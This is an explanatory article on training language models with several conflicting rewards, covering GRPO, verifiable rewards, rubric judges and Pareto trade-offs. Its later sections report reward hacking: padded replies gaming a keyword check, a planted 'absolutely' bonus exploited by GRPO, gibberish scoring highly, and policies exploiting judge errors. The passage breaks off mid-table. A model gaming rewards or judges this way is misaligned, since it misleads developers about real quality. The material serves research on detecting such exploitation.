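# Training language models on several conflicting rewards, and why methods from maths and coding do not carry over directly

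## How a language model is trained on a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a language model, the behaviour is the text it writes, and the score, or reward, comes from a person, a program or another model. The method has worked very well on mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Conversation is harder to score because a reply can be good in one respect and poor in another, and training that improves the first can make the second worse.

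*MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning for role-playing assistants, gives an example in which the prompt casts the model as a 17-year-old high-school student from New Zealand who excels at robotics. The question is how the student would explain neural networks to the class. One model's answer describes layers of artificial neurons, the first of which picks out lines and edges, then moves on to image recognition, self-driving cars and experiments in Python. Another model's answer opens with "Whoa, guys", talks about showing a robot pictures of animals, and makes a bad joke about robot brains. The first answer is more informative, but Liao and colleagues prefer the second because they find the first too technical for the character.

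In Liao and colleagues' training runs, a second language model reads each answer against written criteria and gives it three scores between 0 and 1. Basic dialogue measures whether the reply shows an understanding of the question, persona knowledge whether it fits what the character would know, and style compliance whether it sounds like the character. Each of these is a reward dimension, and the list of scores for one answer is its reward vector. The paper prints the vectors for a randomly chosen group of sixteen answers to a single prompt. One answer scored (1.0, 0.8, 0.0) and another (1.0, 0.0, 0.8). Both got full marks for basic dialogue, but the first scored well on knowledge and got nothing for style, while the second did the reverse. Liao and colleagues observe that long answers with bullet points tend to do well on knowledge and to drift away from the character's style. One answer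 in the same group got full marks on all three dimensions, so the rewards tend to conflict but do not always do so.

### Policy, rollout and reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training, and the reward is the rollout's numerical score.

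*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) expresses the goal of this family of methods as maximising the expected reward, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where θ is the model's parameters, τ is a rollout and R(τ) is its reward. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training uses a sample of rollouts. For each rollout, the algorithm computes the change in the parameters that would make its tokens more probable, and applies that change in proportion to the reward.

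Multiplying each rollout's update by its raw reward works poorly, though. If every rollout earns between 6 and 8, the update makes all of them more probable, including the worst. The update should depend on whether a rollout did better than the policy usually does on that prompt. So the algorithm subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, and multiplies by the difference, which is called the advantage. The tokens of a rollout become more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Algorithms differ largely in how they obtain the baseline.

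### Rewards from human preferences

The training described above needs a reward for every rollout, but no one can write down a formula for a good conversation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with a model of people's choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the approach on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better, because they had found that in some domains people can compare clips more easily than score them. They then fitted a neural network to the choices and used its output as the reward for training the policy. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

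The step from choices to numbers uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. The predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward does not change them.

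Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned this into the standard method for language models. They started with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could continue text but often failed to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that raise this number, with an algorithm from 2017 called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Labellers preferred the resulting model's output to the original GPT-3's,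 although the new model had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

The single score given to each response can combine several criteria. Ouyang and colleagues say that their criteria can conflict, for example when a user asks for something potentially harmful. They put helpfulness first during training, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model learns whichever order is chosen, and its score does not show which criterion was sacrificed. The contractors who produced the training data also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

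A reward model is only an approximation, and hard optimisation tends to turn up responses that it overrates. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The full objective is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours text that the reference model found unlikely. In practice the penalty applies token by token. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.4, the log ratio is log 4, or about 1.39, and with β at 0.05 the choice of that token costs about 0.07 of reward. A small β lets the policy travel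 further in search of reward, and a large one keeps it close to home.

### Rewards from a checking program

Some tasks do not need a reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The recipe keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the response. The function gives a fixed reward, here 10, if the response is verifiably correct, and 0 otherwise. For about 15,000 maths problems, it extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For another 15,000 prompts, it tests whether the response obeys a constraint in the instruction.

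The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes RLHF, where the reward signal comes from subjective human judgement, from RLVR, where it comes from matching the right answer or passing a test suite. The RLVR signal is stronger, but it covers only what the program checks. In *Tulu 3*, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school-level word problems rose from 84.3 to 87.6 with RLVR, while its average over six safety tests, which the reward did not cover, fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The KL penalty is still useful when a program checks the answers. When the team weakened it, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell, though one set of runs showed the opposite trend.

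### Comparing rollouts with each other: GRPO

PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a separate network that is typically about as large as the policy and predicts how much more reward an unfinished response will receive. According to Wang and colleagues, PPO-based RLHF has to hold four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The value model is also hard to train when the only score arrives at the last token.

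*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced an algorithm that does without the value model, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy produces a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the average reward of the group is the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std,

where r_i is its reward, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

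Take four rollouts for one maths problem, of which the first and the last are correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The correct rollouts get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. (This uses the population standard deviation, as Shen and colleagues do. Software that divides by three instead of four gives ±0.87.)

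If the reward for a correct answer in the example were 10, as in the Tulu recipe, the advantages would still be +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. If only one of the four rollouts were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct rollout would then get an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four were correct, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the policy would learn nothing about that problem from the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because each response is compared only with others in its group. DeepSeekMath used 64 samples per prompt.

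For each token, the algorithm then divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. If the advantage is positive, raising this ratio improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1 + ε, and if the advantage is negative, lowering it improves the objective until it reaches 1 − ε. This limit, called clipping, is meant to stop one batch of samples from moving the policy too far, and GRPO takes it from PPO. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, a token that had probability 0.30 when the rollout was produced can improve the objective by rising to 0.36 if the advantage is positive, or by falling to 0.24 if it is negative. The value of ε needs tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later paper from the same company, reports that low values hurt performance while high ones can make training unstable, and it set ε to 10 in one stage of training,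 which leaves hardly any limit.

Every token in a response has the same advantage, A_i. Suppose the student's explanation of neural networks runs to 300 tokens and falls out of character in one sentence. A positive advantage makes that sentence more probable along with the rest, while a negative advantage also makes the good sentences less probable. The algorithm can separate the good sentences from the bad one only by averaging over many rollouts, some of which contain the good sentences without the bad one.

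GRPO keeps the KL penalty but subtracts it from the objective as a separate term, so it does not enter the advantage. The penalty's coefficient was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 also replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty tied the policy to a recent version of itself, and the policy could end up far from where it began over a long run.

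*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) made GRPO widely known. The team applied it to a base model without first doing supervised fine-tuning. They sampled 16 rollouts per question and rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Many variants of GRPO followed within months. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sorts them into work on the update, such as its stability and biases, and work on how to sample, filter and reuse rollouts.

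### Several scores and the trade-offs between them

The GRPO formula above expects one reward per rollout, and the role-playing answers have three. The usual remedy is scalarisation, which turns a reward vector into a single number, most often by a weighted sum:

R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_m r_m.

*Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the standard convention that weights are non-negative and add up to 1. With a weight of one third on each dimension, the knowledgeable answer (1.0, 0.8, 0.0) and the stylish answer (1.0, 0.0, 0.8) both score 0.6.

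Weighted sums of this kind long predate language models. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers commonly arrive at one through "a semi-blind manual process" in which they assign rewards and penalties, train, look at the behaviour, adjust the numbers and train again. Training for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 added accuracy and format rewards with equal weight, and a later stage added a reward for keeping the written reasoning in one language. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, so even training on checkable problems can involve a trade-off once a second quality matters.

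Comparing the average scores of whole policies helps define a trade-off exactly. Suppose four training runs produced four policies with the following made-up averages for knowledge and style. The last two columns give weighted sums, first with equal weights and then with 0.8 on knowledge and 0.2 on style.

| Policy | Knowledge | Style | Equal weights | 0.8 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
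| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

B beats D on both dimensions, so B dominates D and is the better choice under any weights. None of A, B and C dominates another, because moving from one to another gains on one dimension and loses on the other. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) defines a policy as Pareto optimal when no other policy can improve one objective without hurting another. The outcomes of all such policies make up the Pareto front, which here consists of the points for A, B and C. The weights select a point on the front. B scores highest under equal weights, and A scores highest when knowledge has a weight of 0.8.

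The front depends on what the available policies can do, so it can move. If a model could produce answers like the one with full marks every time, the front would shrink to a single point and no trade-off would remain. Otherwise, training has two tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is to get from points like D to the front, which can be done without lowering the score on any dimension. The second is to choose a point on the front, where any gain on one dimension means a loss on another.

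Training on a single dimension does not reliably produce a Pareto optimal policy. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* points out that the best policy for one objective is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy beats it on every objective. A fifth policy, E, that scored 0.9 on knowledge and 0.1 on style would tie with A for the best knowledge score, but A would be better overall because it scores higher on style. A reward for knowledge alone would not favour A over E, whereas adding any positive weight on style would.

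## What maths and coding tasks supply that open-ended dialogue does not

The GRPO formula is the same whether the reward comes from a maths checker or from an opinion about a conversation, so the algorithm can run on dialogue without changes. But maths problems have several convenient properties that do not appear in the formula, and training on dialogue needs substitutes for them. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba study of creative writing, describes a spectrum of tasks, with maths and coding at one end, questions with loosely structured answers in the middle, and creative writing and multi-turn dialogue at the other end.

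### What a checkable answer provides

Comparing a final answer with the known one takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. In dialogue, the usual substitute is a reward model or a judge, meaning a language model that scores responses. Both have to process every response with a large network, and both make mistakes. Even a good reference answer does not allow an exact check, because a reply can be good without resembling it. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks of this kind, such as revising a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. One option was to reward the model's reasoning according to how probable it made the reference revision. But typically only 2–3% of the tokens in a reference depended much on the reasoning, and averaging over all tokens hid their effect. In one example, an attempt in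 which the model gave up scored higher on this average than one in which it correctly worked out how the paper's sections had moved.

A reward that measures only correctness captures most of what matters in maths but misses much of what matters in conversation. StepFun's *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that prolonged RLVR made spoken-dialogue models more accurate on tests but made their replies terse, mechanical and emotionally flat, a problem it calls the "verifiable reward trap". Its benchmarks score written answers, so the claim about flatness rests on the team's own impressions. Still, the mechanism is plausible, since a reward for the right label gives no credit for tone. If tone is rewarded too, someone has to decide how much weight to give it, which isn't necessary when answers are judged only as right or wrong.

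The size of a reward also has no fixed meaning in open-ended dialogue. A reward of 1 for a correct answer means the same thing on every maths problem, whereas a judge's 0.7 for style may be generous on one prompt and harsh on another. GRPO's comparison within a group helps with differences between prompts, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify trivial differences between replies. Suppose a judge gives four equally poor replies 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as if two replies had solved a maths problem and two had not. Four wrong answers to a maths problem would have produced no update. Xu and colleagues observed this problem with a reward based on token probabilities. Even when no response in a group made any meaningful revision, the responses received clearly different advantages, and the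 model eventually collapsed.

Two methods partly address this problem. Both StepFun and Jia and colleagues have the judge compare two responses, so it does not need an absolute scale. The judge can also use a rubric, a written list of criteria for a response. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes criteria with graded scores from yes-or-no criteria. A yes means roughly the same thing across prompts, although the judge can still get it wrong.

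A wrong answer to a maths problem stays wrong however long or confident the response is. Reward models for writing are more likely to score a response higher for its length or confidence. Jia and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with different rewards and algorithms. The one trained with an ordinary reward model wrote responses that were 45% longer on average than the other's, with about seven times as much text explaining how well the response met the request.

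### Criteria that no rollout satisfies

Training needs some rollouts to succeed and others to fail. For maths, engineers can arrange this by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, kept problems that one of their models solved in 20–80% of 16 attempts. Dialogue prompts are harder to sort this way because a response can meet some criteria and miss others. The total reward can vary considerably among rollouts for the same prompt even when they all miss the same criterion.

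*CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion that no rollout satisfies "unexplored". In its example, a rubric has four criteria worth 3, 3, 1 and 1 points, and four rollouts earn 6, 4, 4 and 3 points without any of them satisfying the last criterion. Their advantages are +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15, the same as they would be if that criterion did not exist. The resulting update looks normal but gives no training signal for the missing behaviour, whereas a maths group with no correct answer produces no update, which is easy to notice.

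The example also contains what Xia and colleagues call a suppressed criterion. The second and third rollouts satisfy the other one-point criterion, but both have negative advantages because they did worse on the three-point criteria. The update therefore discourages the useful behaviour along with the rest of each rollout.

To find out how common this is, Xia and colleagues trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions, using eight rollouts per question. Under plain GRPO, 70% to 92% of questions had at least one criterion that all eight rollouts missed, and those questions averaged two to four such criteria. The problem hardly shrank during training, and for the smaller model on medical questions, the share stayed around 91% through all 400 steps. Suppressed criteria affected 25–30% of medical questions and 6–8%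 of scientific ones. The exact shares depend on the judge, but three judges all found unexplored criteria in at least 75% of a sample of medical questions.

Xia and colleagues' method, CriPO, adds a second training signal to GRPO. The model receives its best rollout, the criteria that the whole group missed, and an instruction to revise. The algorithm measures how this extra information changes the model's prediction for each token of the rollout. It then trains the model to make similar predictions without it, using only the tokens where the predictions changed most. A separate correction protects tokens that seem to satisfy a suppressed criterion from negative updates.

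On five sets of medical and scientific questions, the larger model's average score rose from 64.2 to 69.1 with GRPO and to 72.4 with CriPO. The smaller model's rose from 57.4 to 61.2 with GRPO and to 64.1 with CriPO. CriPO took about 7% more training time than GRPO. Two earlier methods that use the rubric to guide the rollouts also beat GRPO, and the better of them came within about a point of CriPO.

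Most of the missing criteria stayed missing, though. GRPO reduced the share of test questions with an unexplored criterion by 3.8 percentage points in medicine and 6.0 in science, and the extra learning signal reduced it by a further 2.8 and 5.5 points. CriPO's responses were also longer. Xia and colleagues attribute the length to richer content, but a longer response also has more chances to satisfy a criterion, and a rubric with only positive weights does not penalise the extra words.

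### Three meanings of conflict

A model may be able to combine knowledge and style even if some rollouts in a group are knowledgeable and others are stylish. Concluding from such a group that the model has to choose between them confuses three kinds of conflict.

A negative correlation means that, among sampled responses to a prompt, those with higher scores on one dimension tend to have lower scores on the other. It describes only what the current policy writes. Suppose three responses have knowledge and style scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9). The correlation is −0.5, yet the third response has the top score on both dimensions, so the correlation alone does not establish a trade-off.

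The gradient for a dimension is the direction of change in the parameters that raises its average score fastest. Two gradients oppose each other when their dot product is negative, which means that a small step along one lowers the other score. Suppose a model had only two parameters, with gradients of (1, 0) for knowledge and (−0.5, 1) for style. The dot product is −0.5, so training on knowledge alone would hurt style. But a small step in the direction (1, 1) improves both, knowledge at a rate of 1 and style at a rate of 0.5. A direction that improves both exists unless one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions. Even when they are exactly opposite, a larger change to the model may improve both scores, because gradients only describe the effects of small changes.

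Two rewards truly trade off only on the Pareto front, where a policy can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. Even then, the two rewards can be positively correlated across rollouts. For example, if some rollouts are more careful than others, their knowledge and style scores will rise and fall together.

Several experiments suggest that apparent conflicts are often of the milder kinds. Xia and colleagues showed their models the criteria that a response had missed, had them revise it, and kept the best of four revisions. These revisions satisfied 43–64% of the missed criteria and raised the total reward by 14 to 20 points out of 100. The models would not have this help in normal use and might not do as well without it. But the missed criteria were evidently mostly compatible with the ones already met.

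StepFun reports that explicit instructions and conversational naturalness can push training in substantially different directions. When the team trained on them in separate stages, the later stage damaged what the model had learned earlier, whereas training on both together was more stable. The resulting model scored 41.2 on a test of multi-turn spoken dialogue, up from 24.6 for its predecessor. Its score stayed at 98.3 on a test of spoken reasoning and fell slightly on spoken maths, from 95.1 to 93.7. The new model also had different supervised training, so the gain in dialogue cannot be attributed to joint reinforcement learning alone. In a more controlled test, Bhaskar and colleagues trained on roughly equal numbers of chat and maths prompts and improved both abilities. These models may have been well inside their Pareto fronts, like policy D in the earlier table, in which case the same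 goals could still conflict later in training.

### Verifiable rewards in role-play and chat

One way to bring RLVR to dialogue is to apply it to the parts that a program can check. *RAIDEN-R1* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this for role-play by training on questions with definite answers about a character's profile or the earlier conversation. For example, if a user asks which city in Fujian the character comes from, the reply earns a reward of 1 if it contains "Fuzhou" and 0 otherwise. A looser version accepts any of several names for the city. A second reward covers format.

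After GRPO training with these rewards, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 88.7% on questions about the conversation and from 86.6% to 88.0% on questions about the profile. Accuracy fell on all four measures that the keyword reward did not target, by between 1 and 4 percentage points on three of them and from 62.8% to 51.4% on the boundaries of what the character should know. *RAIDEN-R1* describes performance on these four measures as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with the drop on boundary questions. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did much more harm, cutting accuracy to 42.7% on the boundary questions and from 86.8% to 15.8% on handling changes of topic.

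The keyword check was exact, but it could still be gamed. A reply could contain the right word alongside irrelevant material such as code snippets, so the team had to add rules that required mostly Chinese text and limited the repetition of special tokens. A programmatic check is hard to game only when what it measures is close to what matters. Among later role-play projects, *Character-R1* (2026) keeps programmatic rewards, which check parts of the model's reasoning and measure how much a reply overlaps with a reference. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a judge, because role-play replies are rarely objectively right or wrong, and takes a weighted sum of three scores.

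A model might also learn to reason by practising on maths problems, then apply that skill to conversation. Bhaskar and colleagues tested how well several models with maths-focused training handled chat and creative writing. The table gives scores for three of them, along with the base Qwen2.5-7B model and the version its developers tuned for general use. WildBench compares a model's answers to real users' requests with GPT-4's answers, on a scale from −100 to 100. Creative writing is scored from 0 to 100.

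| Model | WildBench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −65.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned for general use | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 15.8 | 68.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 7B | 4.9 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −29.8 | 40.1 |

Bhaskar and colleagues stress that all three maths-trained models did worse in chat than the general-purpose version, though two of them did better in creative writing. The comparison is an imperfect test of RLVR, since OpenThinker2 and the DeepSeek model learned by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models. SimpleRL-Zoo was trained from the base model with reinforcement learning and scored about 70 points higher than that model on WildBench, though much of the gain may come from learning to give a complete answer at all. Even so, the weaker chat results look more like a lack of chat training than damage from maths training.

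### Separating the reward from the optimiser

GRPO can work on open-ended tasks, so direct transfer from maths and coding does not always fail. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO with an ordinary weighted rubric raised two models' average scores by 3.8 and 4.9 points, and both models improved on all five test sets. Training them to imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view lowered the average by 5 to 7 points. These were medical and scientific questions, where content probably matters more than manner, and the result does not carry over to every kind of dialogue. In Liao and colleagues' role-playing runs, GRPO could finish below the supervised model it started from.

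In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that GRPO can use a rubric. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.3 across a set of benchmarks when the reward checked only the final answer, and 53.7 when a judge applied a rubric covering facts and reasoning steps. The average reached 55.8 when the model was also shown which criteria its best rollout had failed and revised it. These results are limited evidence about dialogue, because the training questions had known answers and the benchmarks covered maths, science and general knowledge. The rubric also left little room for criteria to conflict, since a response that satisfied every factual criterion received full marks regardless of its reasoning. A rubric with only factual criteria did almost as well as the full one, averaging 53.5.

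The best way to tell a bad reward from a bad optimiser is to change one and hold the other fixed. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a model to write out its reasoning before replying, as in RLVR, but took the reward from a model of human preferences. With GRPO and about 7,500 real user prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average on three chat benchmarks rose from 11.5 to 35.4. With a weaker reward model and everything else unchanged, the average reached only 14.8. A newer, stronger reward model raised it to 39.0, but the score on a general-knowledge test was 47.7, compared with 61.7 under the original reward model.

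The same team found that the instruction-tuned Llama model got worse at following simple instructions, such as "do not use commas", under three different training methods. Its test score fell from 72.3 to 57.1 with GRPO, to 54.9 with PPO, and slightly, to 69.3, with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response obeyed such an instruction. A short program could have checked for commas perfectly, so a maths-style reward would have worked better for this part of the task.

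They also planted a fault in the reward by adding a bonus of half a standard deviation to any response that contained the word "absolutely". GRPO was so effective at raising the reward that the share of rollouts with the word went from 1% to 96% within 70 steps.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues applied GRPO with an ordinary reward model to a base model, and some of the output degenerated into gibberish. This model still scored 8.87 on the public WritingBench benchmark, the highest in the comparison, while the team's own scoring model gave it 2.83. Their alternative picks one rollout from the group at random and has a judge compare the others with it. A rollout gets an advantage of +1 if it wins and −1 if it does not. The team's scoring model gave this version 3.84, but it changed both the reward and the algorithm, so the comparison cannot show which of the two caused the first model's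 problems.

The starting point also mattered. When Jia and colleagues started from a model with supervised training in writing, GRPO with the ordinary reward model raised the in-house score from 3.31 to 3.69, while the new method reached 3.93. When people compared the two resulting models on 166 prompts, the new method won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, a margin that chance could easily produce.

Some of the shortfall does come from the optimiser. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, CriPO finished about 3 points higher than GRPO with the same rubrics, judge and training questions. The rubrics already contained the information needed for that improvement, but GRPO could not use it.

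## Scoring several dimensions with a judge, and how training exploits its errors

A single low score does not show whether a reply was wrong, rude or too long. Scoring each dimension separately keeps that detail. But the scores still come from a language model that makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to reinforce replies that the judge mistakenly scores too high.

### Reward models with several outputs

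Developers can train a separate reward model for each dimension or a single model with several outputs. The single model requires examples that people have rated on every dimension. In HelpSteer, a dataset of this kind that Nvidia released in 2023, annotators rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts ratings on 19 dimensions, and a small extra network uses the prompt to set the weights for combining them.

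Such a model can score only the dimensions in its training data, which are the same for every prompt. It can also be less accurate than a model with a single output. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models on four benchmarks that test whether a model prefers the better response. ArmoRM averaged 63.4, while Skywork-Reward-V2, a later model of the same size with a single output, averaged 84.3. The Skywork team had 26 million pairs of responses to train on, so the difference may be due more to data than to the number of outputs.

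### Rubrics for individual prompts

With a rubric, every prompt can have its own criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used strong language models to write criteria for about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. For each prompt, the model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria that a judge could check without further context. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Pitfall criteria cover common mistakes but are worded positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a response earns credit for avoiding the mistake.

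Gunjal and colleagues turned the criteria into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is

r = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k),

where c_j is 1 if the response satisfies criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each type and a response satisfies all but the important one. Its reward is 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. No one has to choose numerical weights, but no one can see how the judge weighed the criteria either.

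The team used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. One comparison used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The team trained the models on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. All three rubric rewards in the table used implicit aggregation.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
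|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric from a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric from people | 34.8 |
| Rubric from a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9 |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. The weakest rubric reward scored only 0.3 points higher than rating against a reference answer, though Gunjal and colleagues describe it as significantly better. Much of a rubric's value seems to come from the expert knowledge in it. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

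GPT-4o-mini also scored the final test, so a policy that had only learned to produce answers this judge rates highly would have done well on it. Learning the judge's preferences would not explain the improvement on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where the best rubric-trained model scored 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's plain ratings. Rubrics also made the judges more accurate. When judges of various sizes chose between an answer that medical practitioners had approved and an altered version, a rubric helped all of them, and it helped the small ones most.

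### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

To avoid relying on a constant standard across prompts, Jia and colleagues' system, OpenRS, has the judge compare two responses at a time. The judge first lists the main differences between them. It then writes weighted criteria about those differences, following a fixed document of general principles. For each criterion k, it gives a verdict v_k from −2, if the first response is much worse, to 2, if it is much better. A program combines the verdicts:

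s = (w_1 v_1 + … + w_K v_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K).

With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and verdicts of +1, −2 and 0, the weighted average is (3 − 4 + 0) / 6, or −0.17, so the first response narrowly loses. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 rollouts would take 120 comparisons. OpenRS needs only 15 because it compares the rollouts with one randomly chosen member of the group, as *Writing-Zero* did. Separate programs check requirements such as word counts and formatting, and add to or subtract from the reward.

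With the same judge, the pairwise version averaged 89.4 on the four reward-model benchmarks, and a version that scored responses singly averaged 86.1. Pairwise comparison also did better on average when the team trained the same in-house model separately with each of three rewards and tested the results on five public benchmarks. The average was 68.4 with an ordinary reward model, 69.4 with single scoring and 71.3 with pairwise comparison. About half of the gain from single scoring to pairwise comparison came from a test of how well a model judges creative writing, and doing better on that test does not obviously mean better conversation. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the ordinary reward model did best, with 82.2 against 81.2 for pairwise comparison.

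### How training exploits a judge's errors

A rubric score can rise even when the responses don't improve. The judge may misapply the rubric, for example by crediting advice that the response does not contain. Or the rubric may omit something important, such as a penalty for false statements. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two faults separately. They looked for the judge's errors by comparing the training judge with better judges on the same rubric, then looked for the rubric's omissions by having those better judges score responses without the rubric.

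They used GRPO to train a version of Qwen2.5-7B that could already follow instructions. In both medicine and science, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. The table compares the two judges with the panel's majority on responses the model gave before reinforcement learning.

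| Judge | Domain | Agreement | Wrong credit | Wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the wrong credits false positives. The percentages are shares of all the judge's decisions about individual criteria. The false-positive percentages would be higher if they were calculated only over the criteria that a response failed to meet.

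To follow the errors during training, the team checked the policy every 25 steps and looked at newly credited criteria, which the training judge credited at the current check but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Here is a made-up example with five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at previous check | Credited now | Panel members rejecting it |
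|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| B | 4 | No | Yes | 0 |
| C | 3 | No | Yes | 3 |
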